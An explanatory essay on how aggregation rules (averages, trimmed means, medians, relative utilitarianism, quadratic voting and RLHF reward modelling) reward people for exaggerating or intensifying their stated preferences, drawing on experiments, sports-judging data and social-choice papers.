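
180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and about 125° for a minority of 45%. Beyond this limit, if the majority turns its report far enough to cancel the minority's pull, the minority can do better by pulling the average round the other way. The majority then has to change its report again, and the cycle repeats, so groups that are similar in size and strongly opposed would never settle on a pair of reports.

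In equilibrium, the majority always exaggerates its difference from the minority. The minority reports an arrow at 90° to the majority's true one, which exaggerates the difference if the groups are less than 90° apart but moves towards the majority if they are further apart. So averaging arrows rewards extreme positions less consistently than averaging points on a line does, and the majority wins because of its size.

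The model makes strategic reporting easier than it would be in practice. Each group knows the other's size and preferences and reports its weights directly, while the real participants only chose between pictures of two accidents. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't need to coordinate, but members would still need to know which way the average leaned.

Taking the median of each weight would make honest reporting everyone's best strategy in this model, but it wouldn't help the minority, because the majority would win every dispute even when everyone was honest. Random dictatorship would give the minority its 30% on average, but with the drawbacks already described.

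### Dropping the most extreme reports

A common compromise between the average and the median is to drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. Figure skating has used this method, and the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark dropped the top and bottom quarters. It seems like this should discourage exaggeration, since an extreme report will not count.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging may not stop people from gaining by exaggerating. The five people setting the medical chatbot have ideal points 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If they all report honestly, the rule drops 1 and 8 and averages the rest to get 3.67. The person at 8 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the rule drops the highest report anyway. But if the person at 6 reports 10, the rule drops her 10 and counts the 8, which raises the outcome to 4.33. The person at 8 can then raise it to 5 by also reporting 10.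 The people who want a lower outcome can respond by exaggerating in the other direction.

Louis and colleagues show where this leads. Unless the rule drops everything except the median, everyone whose ideal point is below the equilibrium outcome reports the bottom of the scale, and everyone above it reports the top. At most one person does anything else. For the chatbot group, the outcomes are as follows:

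| Rule | Outcome if all are honest | Equilibrium outcome | Total distance in equilibrium | Distance for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Average without highest and lowest | 3.67 | 3.33 | 11.33 | 4.67 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

Dropping extreme reports moves the equilibrium towards the median without removing the exaggeration. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the paper, finds the same trade-off in general: trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst.

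The prediction depends on a demanding kind of equilibrium, in which no group of people could gain by changing their reports together. If we require only that no single person could gain by changing their report, any outcome is possible under a trimmed average. For instance, if all five people reported 9, the rule would drop any single report that differed, so nobody could change the result alone.

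A rule can discourage extreme reports more strongly by removing an outlier's influence. In *Consensus Seeking*, Franaszek and Lewandowski study a Borda count that excludes all the scores of the juror who differs most from the average, which gives jurors a reason to move towards the average. They conclude that this is likely to reduce manipulation when jurors mostly agree to begin with. But it also gives a juror with a sincere and unusual opinion a reason to hide it, so jurors may conform instead of exaggerating.

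### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test these predictions by assigning people ideal points and paying them more the closer the outcome is to their point. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) did this with a group that chose the quantity of a public good by averaging its votes, to test whether people would vote for their assigned preference or manipulate their vote. Puppe and Rollmann found that many people understand how to exaggerate under an average, and they describe this finding as in line with that study.

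Louis and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Everyone could see the others' ideal points and watch the votes change until time ran out. A third of the students used the average of the votes, a third used the average without the highest and lowest votes, and a third used the median.

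| Average distance, in points | Average | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a vote and the voter's ideal point | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the middle voter only | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Between the outcome and the middle voter's ideal point | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Under both kinds of average, most votes were at one end of the scale. Trimming reduced overall exaggeration only from 20.3 to 19.5, which was not a statistically significant drop. Outcomes under both rules were closer to the equilibrium than to the result of honest voting. In a statistical model that combined the two predictions, the equilibrium prediction got 77% of the weight.

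Even under the median, people at the extremes voted 18.6 points from their ideal points, about as far as under the average. These votes rarely changed the outcome, but a designer who used the median would be wrong to treat them as an honest record of people's values.

Puppe and Rollmann found the same in Germany, where 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units among three projects. Half used the average and half used the scaled median. Only 6.2% of votes under the average were honest, and only 19.0% under the median. But if everyone else had been honest, about 60% of votes under the median would have served the voter as well as any other vote. Many people therefore misreported when they had nothing to gain or lose by it. Some said afterwards that they had been trying to irritate the others.

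Under the average, participants voted less honestly as they gained experience. When they did not know each other's ideal points, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. Under the scaled median, none of the people in Person 1's position found the misreport that would have given them exactly what they wanted. Exaggerating under an average is easier than finding that misreport. A rule that can be manipulated in theory may therefore be safe in practice if the manipulation is hard to work out.

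Average payoffs were also about 18% higher under the median, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideal points so that the most obvious equilibrium was the same under both rules. Under the average, everyone's mistakes affect the outcome. Puppe and Rollmann acknowledge that the size of the advantage could be different with other sets of ideal points.

These results may overstate how much people would exaggerate outside the laboratory. Participants play the same game repeatedly for money, which teaches them how to exploit the rule. They also cannot change their assigned ideal points, so the experiments provide evidence about whether people misreport their preferences, but not about whether they adopt more extreme ones.

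### Judges who favour their compatriots

Judged sports offer evidence from professionals whose decisions have real consequences. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that winter sports judges favoured athletes from their own country, and that the bias was larger where scoring was more subjective, as in ice dancing. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites his study and similar findings from gymnastics, diving and dressage.

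Krumer and colleagues used a rule change in freeski halfpipe to test whether trimming reduces this bias. Until the 2018/19 season, the final score was the average of five judges' scores out of 100. The sport then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. They collected 29,383 scores from 2013 to 2024 and compared the scores of judges who shared a skier's nationality with the other judges' scores for the same run.

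Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did. With five judges, this added only about 0.07 points to the skier's final score. After the change, the bias was 0.125 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges had also given compatriots the highest score on the panel in 28% of cases, compared with 20% expected from an unbiased judge. Afterwards, they did so in 19% of cases in men's events and 21% in women's, compared with an expected 17%.

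This evidence for trimming is weaker than it first appears, although it looks more favourable than the laboratory results. The fall of 0.24 points was not statistically significant across all events. The bias fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.64 to 0.11, but hardly changed in women's finals, from 0.48 to 0.47. Adding a sixth judge could have removed up to a fifth of the original bias even if nobody scored differently. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges' scores at about the same time.

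If trimming did change the judges' behaviour, concern for their reputations may explain it better than the effect on the final score. A judge who gives the highest score can still help a compatriot, because the rule then drops that score and counts another judge's high score instead of dropping it. But the published results mark the dropped scores, so everyone can see which judges gave extreme ones. The chatbot's five users would not face this pressure if their reports were anonymous.

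The scores also can't show whether a judge was dishonest. Some judges may have deliberately given a compatriot more than they thought the run deserved, while others may have sincerely thought the run was better, perhaps because they had watched the skier train for years and come to admire her style.

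## Intense preferences: what adding up utilities rewards

A sum of utilities depends on how strongly people care, unlike the average or median of their ideal points. It can therefore give people a reason to care more, or to appear to care more.

Suppose three people must decide whether a chatbot should give blunt or gentle answers. One prefers blunt answers by 3 units of utility, and the other two prefer gentle answers by 1 unit each. Under a rule that adds up utilities, blunt answers win 3 to 2. If the first person's preference were as mild as the others', she would lose 2 to 1. Someone whose utilities are three times as large counts three times as much on every question the rule decides.

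If the rule uses the utilities people report, she could claim a preference of 30 units instead of 3, and the others could respond by claiming 100. Nothing limits the claims, so there is no equilibrium.

She could also really come to care more. In the earlier examples, a person who adopted a more extreme ideal point ended up less satisfied with the outcome he had wanted. Someone who grows more attached to an option she already favours doesn't have that drawback. If her preference for blunt answers rises from 1 unit to 3, she wins a decision she would have lost, and she values the win more than she would have before. The change makes her worse off only if she loses, because she then minds three times as much.

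### The utility monster

The best-known objection to adding up utilities comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined utility monsters, beings who gain far more utility from any sacrifice by other people than those people lose. If a loaf of bread gives an ordinary person 1 unit of utility and gives the monster 100, the total rises by 99 each time someone gives the monster a loaf. The same is true of anything else people have, including their lives. Nozick thought it unacceptable that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster.

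Nozick was arguing against a moral theory in which only totals matter. As Essential Scholars (2022) explain, utilitarianism in itself places no limits on how we may treat a person, so long as the good achieved outweighs the bad. Nozick believed in such limits, which he called side constraints. He brought up the utility monster while discussing animals. He was considering the view that we may never sacrifice people for others' benefit but may sacrifice animals whenever the benefit is greater than their loss. If people always gained far more from an animal's death than the animal lost, people would be utility monsters in relation to animals. Nozick suggested that even this mixed view would then make animals too subordinate.

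The monster is telling the truth about its utility, and it hasn't cultivated its appetites to gain influence. Adding up utilities would still favor giving it the bread even if everyone's utility were measured perfectly. For a designer, the objection is therefore about what the rule should do with accurate information.

One reply is that benefits usually shrink as people get more of something. Suppose the value of an extra loaf is inversely proportional to the number of loaves a person already has, but the monster gets 100 times as much from it as anyone else with the same number would. If the monster shares the bread with 100 ordinary people, the total benefit is greatest when it has half and each of the others has a two-hundredth. This is very unequal, but everyone gets some bread. But Nozick's definition excludes this case, because his monster gains more from *any* sacrifice than others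 lose, so the reply works only as a claim that no such being exists.

Another reply accepts the conclusion. If a hospital has one dose of a drug, most people would give it to the patient it would help most, even if that patient is already better off than the others. A defender of utilitarianism can say that the monster's case is the same and only seems wrong because we can't imagine gains so large. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that he also thought a large enough population could produce similar results, and it is not hard to imagine more people.

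A critic can instead change the formula so that a gain counts for less the better off its recipient already is, which weakens the utility monster's claim to resources as it receives more. How much the claim weakens depends on how steeply the formula discounts gains to the well-off, and a large enough advantage can overcome any fixed discount.

### Digital minds that gain more than people do

Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make the thought experiment real. They describe several ways a conscious digital mind might become a *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a human brain, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It could also need less energy than a person. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital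 minds for a year, the same energy would provide 120 months of life instead of 1.

More speculatively, it might feel pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing in moments, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind would not face that imbalance.

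They add that people who reject utilitarianism also have a problem. Someone who would never kill one being to feed another may still think that public aid should go where it does the most good, and digital minds could then have a stronger claim to that aid than people.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a person with the claim that a great many together could. The difference matters when choosing an aggregation rule because a single mind with enormous utilities gains influence only under a rule that counts intensity, while a thousand copies of a mind with ordinary preferences would gain influence through their numbers even under majority voting.

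Strictly adding up utilities can also rule out a compromise that would reduce the total only slightly. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. The compromise is about 99.99% as good by the standard of total utility. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because advanced AI would make total resources so large. Maximising total utility would still mean choosing the first option, which leaves humans nothing.

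These examples mostly concern pleasure or length of life. Shulman and Bostrom think a superhumanly strong *preference* is harder to define, because different people's utilities have no common unit.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Normalisation settles the unit by decree. The version that sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 replaces a person's utility for an option x with

(U(x) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst))

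Adding up the results is called *relative utilitarianism*. In the choice between blunt and gentle answers, each person's gap becomes 1, so gentle answers win by 2 to 1, as they would under majority voting. Tripling someone's utilities changes nothing, because the division cancels the factor of 3. Nozick's monster also gets a range of 1, no matter how much it enjoys the bread.

Relative utilitarianism has a theoretical justification as well as a practical one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, applied them to preferences over gambles, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

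Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation of relative utilitarianism. They begin with Harsanyi's weighted sum, which allows the weights to depend on everyone's preferences, so a planner could give someone extra weight because her preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, perhaps to protect a minority. Their separability condition rules this out by requiring the trade-off between two people's interests to depend only on the preferences of those two. Another condition concerns options that everyone regards as equivalent to gambles over the remaining options. If people change their minds only about which gambles those are, the trade-offs must stay the same. Together with equal treatment of all individuals, these conditions lead to relative utilitarianism. Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose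 and do not argue that a planner ought to choose that way.

Relative utilitarianism therefore doesn't give people more influence just because their preferences are far from other people's. But each person's influence does depend on which options are under consideration. Suppose Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A. With only these two options, they tie. Now someone adds option C, which Ann considers slightly worse than B and Ben considers a catastrophe.

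| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0 |

A now wins easily. Ben's views about A and B haven't changed, but he dreads C so much that the gap between A and B now covers only a small part of his scale. Ann would therefore gain by getting the list to include an option Ben dreads, even though nobody would choose it.

Shulman and Bostrom have three objections to giving everyone equal influence in this way. A digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. The method leaves out the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. And powerful parties might refuse to cooperate, since they would get no more weight than parties with no power or alternatives. A designer who wants to stop utility monsters from taking over may accept these drawbacks, but the thermostat example shows that someone must still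 decide who counts as a stakeholder before normalising anything.

### Equal range or equal variance

Scoring a person's worst option 0 and best option 1 uses only two of their utilities to set their scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this gives too much influence to people, or moral theories, that sort all options into two classes. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh each theory fairly, but the mathematics also applies to combining several people's preferences.

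In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the first theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the second. Losing her family is only a tiny fraction as bad as that on the second theory. Under the rule, she should therefore not lie, even if her confidence in the absolute ban were only 0.000001%.

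They prefer to equalise the *variance*, which is the average squared distance between a person's utility for each option and their average utility across all the options. The rule rescales people's utilities so that everyone's variance is the same.

In a small example of the effect, Xavier considers five of ten options acceptable and five unacceptable, and makes no other distinctions. Yasmin considers one option wonderful, one terrible and the other eight equally middling. Xavier finds her wonderful option unacceptable.

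| Normalisation | What Xavier loses if Yasmin's favourite replaces a middling option he accepts | What Yasmin gains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal variance, set to 1 | 2 | 2.24 |

The group chooses an option Xavier accepts when utilities are scaled to equal ranges, but Yasmin's favourite when they are scaled to equal variances. Xavier's black-and-white view gives him a large utility gap between many pairs of options, so equalising the variances shrinks all his gaps.

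Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer a more general argument for equal variance. A person who is indifferent between all the options has no say, so we might measure how much say someone has by how far her utilities are from indifference. If we treat the list of utilities as a point in space and measure distance in a straight line, equal say means equal variance. Other distance measures give other normalisations, including equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, and they recommend equal variance only tentatively.

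People can still gain by misreporting under this normalisation. If Yasmin knew that only two of the ten options had a chance of winning, she would have the most influence by putting those two at opposite ends of her scale and the other eight exactly halfway between. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of the three, every normalisation lets people gain by lying unless it makes someone a dictator or sometimes passes over an option that would be better for everyone.

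### Single-mindedness still pays

Normalisation removes the reward for caring more about everything. But when an objective covers several issues, someone can still gain by caring more about one of them and less about the others.

P and Q are choosing two rules for an AI assistant. They disagree about whether it may discuss politics but agree that it should keep conversations private. Each has a utility of 1 for getting their way on both issues and 0 for losing both. P assigns 0.5 to each issue, while Q assigns 0.6 to politics and 0.4 to privacy. Adding up their utilities gives Q their way on politics, by 0.6 to 0.5, and the privacy rule passes unopposed.

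If P comes to weigh the issues 0.9 and 0.1, she wins issue 1 by 0.9 to 0.6. Issue 2, privacy, still passes because Q supports it. By her original standards, her utility rises from 0.5 to 1. She gains by shifting weight from privacy, which they both want, to the issue they dispute.

Q can do the same. The danger can be seen with a third person, R, who puts 0.3 on having conversations shared with researchers and the other 0.7 on something P and Q don't care about.

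| Weight on issue 1 | Winner of issue 1 | Support for issue 2, against 0.3 | P's utility, by original weights | Q's utility, by original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P 0.5, Q 0.6 | Q | 0.9, passes | 0.5 | 1 |
| P 0.9, Q 0.6 | P | 0.5, passes | 1 | 0.4 |
| P 0.9, Q 0.9 | Tie, decided by a coin toss | 0.2, fails | 0.25 | 0.3 |

When both concentrate on politics, neither gives their shared concern enough support, and a weak opponent defeats it. Their political dispute ends in a coin toss, and both are worse off than if they had been honest.

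What happens next depends on whether P and Q have changed only their reports or their actual preferences. If P is only pretending, she would do better to back down, because an honest report would save the privacy rule and give her 0.5 instead of 0.25. Q would also gain by backing down, though each would rather the other did it. But if they have really come to weigh politics at 0.9 and privacy at 0.1, neither wants to back down, because the coin toss is now worth 0.45 to each of them, while losing on politics and saving privacy would be worth only 0.1.

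Equal variance rewards single-mindedness less than equal range does. When the issues are separate yes-or-no questions, equal range makes each person's weights add up to 1, while equal variance makes the *squares* of the weights add up to the same total for everyone. If someone who cared equally about ten issues comes to care about only one, her influence on that issue grows tenfold under equal range but only about threefold under equal variance. P would still win the political dispute under equal variance by concentrating on it. Normalising each issue separately would remove the reward, but only by ignoring which issues matter most to each person.

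### What happens when everyone distorts

The economist Joel Sobel (2001) studied how relative utilitarianism divides goods when everyone misreports. His paper, *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, reached a more reassuring conclusion than the standoff between P and Q might suggest.

In his model, several people want to divide a supply of goods. Each reports a utility function, which may be false. The reported function must increase as the person gets more, and must be concave, meaning that each extra amount adds no more than the one before. The rule picks the division that maximises the normalised sum of the reports. The 1998 working-paper version compares the outcomes with the divisions that would result if everyone had the same amount of money and bought what they truly liked best, at prices that matched supply and demand, with nobody able to buy more of a good than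 exists. According to that version, these divisions are always equilibrium outcomes, and under some conditions they are the only ones in which nobody randomises.

Such a division has two attractive properties. Nobody prefers another person's share, because everyone had the same income and could have bought that share instead. And no other division would make everyone better off.

Dividing a cake shows why distortion can lead there. Ann's utility rises evenly with the size of her slice. Ben's is the square root of his share, so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and a quarter of the cake gives him half the satisfaction of the whole. If both report their utilities honestly, the normalised sum is greatest when Ann gets three quarters and Ben gets one quarter, because Ben is easier to satisfy. But Ben could claim that half the cake would satisfy him completely and that each crumb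 up to that point counts equally. Each crumb in his half would then count for twice as much as one of Ann's, so he would get half. If Ann makes the same claim, the sum is still greatest when they split the cake equally.

Ben concentrates his whole scale on the disputed part of the cake, much as P concentrated hers on politics. He doesn't claim to want more in total, since normalisation would cancel that. Here the result is an equal split. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had already found a similar pattern for two-party bargaining.

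The result applies less well to an objective that everyone must share. Sobel's theorem assumes goods that can be divided between people, as Ann and Ben can divide a cake, and people who care about different things can trade such goods. P and Q can't each have their own rule about what the same assistant says, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that exaggeration would be harmless when they choose its values together.

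### Exaggeration in large elections

Many practical rules replace utility with a score. In score voting, each voter rates every option on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. The scale prevents anyone from claiming a preference of 30 units. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, found that in equilibrium, strategic voters in large elections with several candidates exaggerate rather than use the numbers in between.

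This happens because one voter's points are a tiny part of the total, so the chance that they change the winner is roughly proportional to how many she gives. If raising an option's score by 1 point helps her on balance, raising it by 10 helps about ten times as much, so she gives it 10. If raising the score hurts her on balance, she gives it 0. Score voting then becomes approval voting, and a voter who likes an option a little may hand in the same ballot as one who adores it.

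Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, generalise this to other rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it has some effect and is not a mixture of other available ballots. A score of 5, for example, is not extremal because it is a mixture of 0 and 10. If two rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, they give strategic voters the same choices in large elections. Adding more steps between 0 and 10 therefore gives strategic voters no new reason to reveal how much they care.

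The result fails in small groups, where a single ballot can make up a large difference. Consider a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, and thinks these two sets of totals from the other voters equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second possibility | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The voter gives A 10 points and C none. If she gives B 10 points, B wins in both cases. If she gives B none, A wins in the first case but C wins in the second. If she gives B 5 points, A wins the first by 10 to 9, and B wins the second by 13 to 12. The middle score gets her the best result she can achieve in each case. A panel of a dozen people may therefore give more informative scores than a million users would, though the voter in this example chose the middle score because of her expectations about others, not because of how much she likes B.

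### Charging for intensity

Quadratic voting is one response to this problem. It lets people cast several votes on a proposal but charges more for each extra vote. Casting v votes costs v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9.

Say a voter would gain $10 on average from each extra vote, which is what she would pay to get her way multiplied by the chance that one more vote decides the result. Her fifth vote costs $9 and her sixth costs $11, so she buys five, paying $25 for an expected gain of $50. If she pretends to care more and buys eight, she pays $64 for votes worth $80, and her net gain falls from $25 to $16. Someone who cares twice as much would buy ten votes. The number of votes is therefore proportional to the strength of the preference, which a flat price could not achieve. At a flat price of $8, she would want to buy as many votes as she could, and someone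 who valued each vote at $7 would buy none.

Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl argued in *Quadratic Voting* (2018) that in large groups, quadratic voting produces decisions close to those with the greatest total value, measured by what people would pay. That measure favours the rich, who can pay more for the same satisfaction. Many versions avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits to spend across several proposals.

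With credits, quadratic voting closely resembles equal-variance normalisation. If P has 100 credits and values politics and privacy equally, she casts about 7.1 votes on each, since 7.1² is about 50. Q casts about 8.3 votes on politics and 5.5 on privacy. The squares of each person's votes add up to 100, just as the squares of their weights add up to a fixed total under equal variance. P does best by casting votes in proportion to how much she cares about each issue if she thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on either. If she knows privacy is safe and the political vote is close, she should move credits to politics, and the earlier problem returns.

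Experiments suggest that having to budget votes changes how people express their views. In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), David Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with ordinary agreement scales in surveys, where a strong answer on one issue doesn't limit answers on others. Many answers on those scales piled up at the ends, while answers under quadratic voting spread more smoothly around the middle. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2019), Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting on four proposals prepared for California's 2016 ballot. They compared it with majority voting and with storable votes, a simpler scheme that lets voters concentrate their votes on the proposals they care about most. Quadratic voting and storable votes both let minorities win sometimes and raised expected welfare above that under majority voting. Quadratic voting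 raised average welfare more, but also more often let a minority win when it should have lost.

Neither study shows whether people would come to care more about an issue if they used quadratic voting for years. The voter who values each vote at $10 has no reason of her own to start caring more. If she really came to value each vote at $16, she would buy the same eight votes for $64, which by her present standards is as bad a bargain as pretending. But if her feelings did change, for whatever reason, she would have more influence than before, and the extra votes would then be worth their price to her.

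Other people may have a reason to change a voter's feelings. A campaigner who persuades a thousand supporters to care twice as much about her cause can expect twice as many votes from them at no extra cost to herself, although the supporters will pay four times as much as before.

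## Training on human feedback: consistency is read as strength

Unlike quadratic voting, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, doesn't charge people for claiming stronger preferences. In its basic form, *labellers*, the people who compare a model's answers, say only which of two answers is better, not how strongly they prefer it. The developer then infers strength from how consistently labellers choose one answer over the other. Someone who always makes the same choice therefore counts for more than someone who sometimes wavers.

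### How choices become rewards

The developer first fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is 1 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. The developer finds the rewards that best fit the recorded choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards.

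If labellers choose A in a share p of comparisons, inverting the formula gives a best-fitting difference of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose two labellers each compare A and B ten times. The first picks A 6 times, and the second picks B every time. The developer pools their choices, so B wins 14 of 20 comparisons and the fitted reward difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in B's favour. If the second labeller had been only as consistent as the first, picking B 6 times, each answer would have won 10 comparisons and the difference would be 0.

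The inference makes some sense, because people hesitate more when they like two options almost equally. But they can be consistent for other reasons. The second labeller may care a great deal about which answer users get, or she may always pick the shorter one. The man who made up his mind last year about the medical chatbot would choose the same way every time, though he would barely notice the difference. The mother of the child with epilepsy might go back and forth because she sees a danger in both answers. Because his choices are more consistent, the reward model would assign him a stronger preference than her.

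Pooling limits how much anyone can gain from this. A labeller who picks B 9 times in 10 would pick it almost 99 times in 100 if her preference were twice as strong. That adds less than one vote for B in every ten comparisons.

### A Borda count over answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers as a Borda count would, by their average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps rewards from growing without limit. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual win rate gets the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any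 reward.

Another of their results is that an answer's score is the average, across labellers, of the share of answers that each labeller likes less. This puts everyone on a common scale, as normalisation does, but it uses only the order of each person's preferences, not their strength.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Suppose a mention lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of customers and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grants would raise average utility by 1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons. The low-income students can't change the result by caring more, because they already choose the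 mention every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as simply a flaw, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

They also proved that no method can always correctly rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone. In their model, each labeller always chooses the answer she prefers, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it.

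Labellers can gain by misreporting, as voters can under any Borda count. In the earlier election between A, B and C, two supporters of A got A elected by ranking its close rival B last. As labellers, they could get the same result by falsely marking C as better than B whenever that pair came up. They could still compare A with B honestly, so a supervisor who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong.

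*Aggregation* extends the link with the Borda count to direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also explains that the link may not hold exactly in practice, because developers may show labellers some types of answer more often, such as long or controversial ones, and different groups of labellers may judge different pairs. Either practice changes the voting rule, so a labeller trying to exploit it would have to guess how the developer had chosen the pairs.

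### Choosing the better answer every time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe pooled training differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show that the trained model affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the questions in training are like those the model gets in use.

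Their model also chooses between two answers using its learned probabilities, so the answer with the lower reward still appears sometimes. The Borda result is about which answer has the highest reward, and this matters most if the developer trains the chatbot to give that answer every time.

Under these assumptions, and if labellers waver as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a labeller always gains by labelling as if her preference were stronger. Say she prefers B to A by 1 unit and supplies half of the labels:

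| How she labels | How often she picks B | Rise in the share of B answers |
|---|---|---|
| As strongly as she feels | 73% | |
| As if she felt three times as strongly | 95% | 11 points |
| Always B | 100% | 13 points |

In this model, an "honest" labeller picks the answer she likes less 27% of the time. The labeller in the last row always picks the answer she prefers. It would be strange to call her dishonest, since most developers would ask her to do exactly that.

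If everyone labels this way, strength of preference no longer counts, as happens when every voter in a large election gives only the highest and lowest scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training then becomes strategyproof, because each label is just a vote on one question. If each labeller also supplies the same share of labels on every question, the result is equivalent to random dictatorship. Any remaining difference from random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive.

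A labeller who wavers therefore has some reason to become firmer in her views as well as in her labels. She already wants the extra B answers, so adopting the stronger preference doesn't leave her worse off by her present standards. But once she picks B every time, she gains nothing by caring more about it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. The worst case is when a few people with a very strong preference face a large majority with a weak one, as with the Pell Grants. They also estimate the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The loss was limited in all four, and in the kidney and food data people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which way to decide.

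They also consider protecting such minorities by maximising total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The low-income students could benefit, but so could anyone whose preferences were opposed enough to everyone else's. The minimum can therefore reward extreme preferences even when the rest of the rule does not.

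### How one labeller can ruin the result

Because pooling can override minorities, some researchers have proposed estimating each labeller's preferences separately and then combining them. This can remove the limit on each person's influence. If a developer fitted the second labeller's ten choices of B separately, the difference in reward would have no upper limit unless the developer imposed one.

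*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analysed how labellers could use that influence. In its model, each of k labellers judges n pairs of answers chosen by the developer. A labeller's utility is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as accuracy or politeness. She can label honestly or label as if she had different weights. She wants the trained model to act as she prefers, while the developer wants the highest average utility.

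In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Answer a has half a unit of each feature. Answer b has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, answer a wins with a total utility of 1, against 0.75 for answer b. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2, with a weight of −1, the two labellers' weights on that feature cancel out. Answer b then wins, and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

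She would do equally well if she really came to dislike feature 2. Since b contains none of it, the dislike would never bother her. This rule can therefore reward someone for coming to dislike what other people want.

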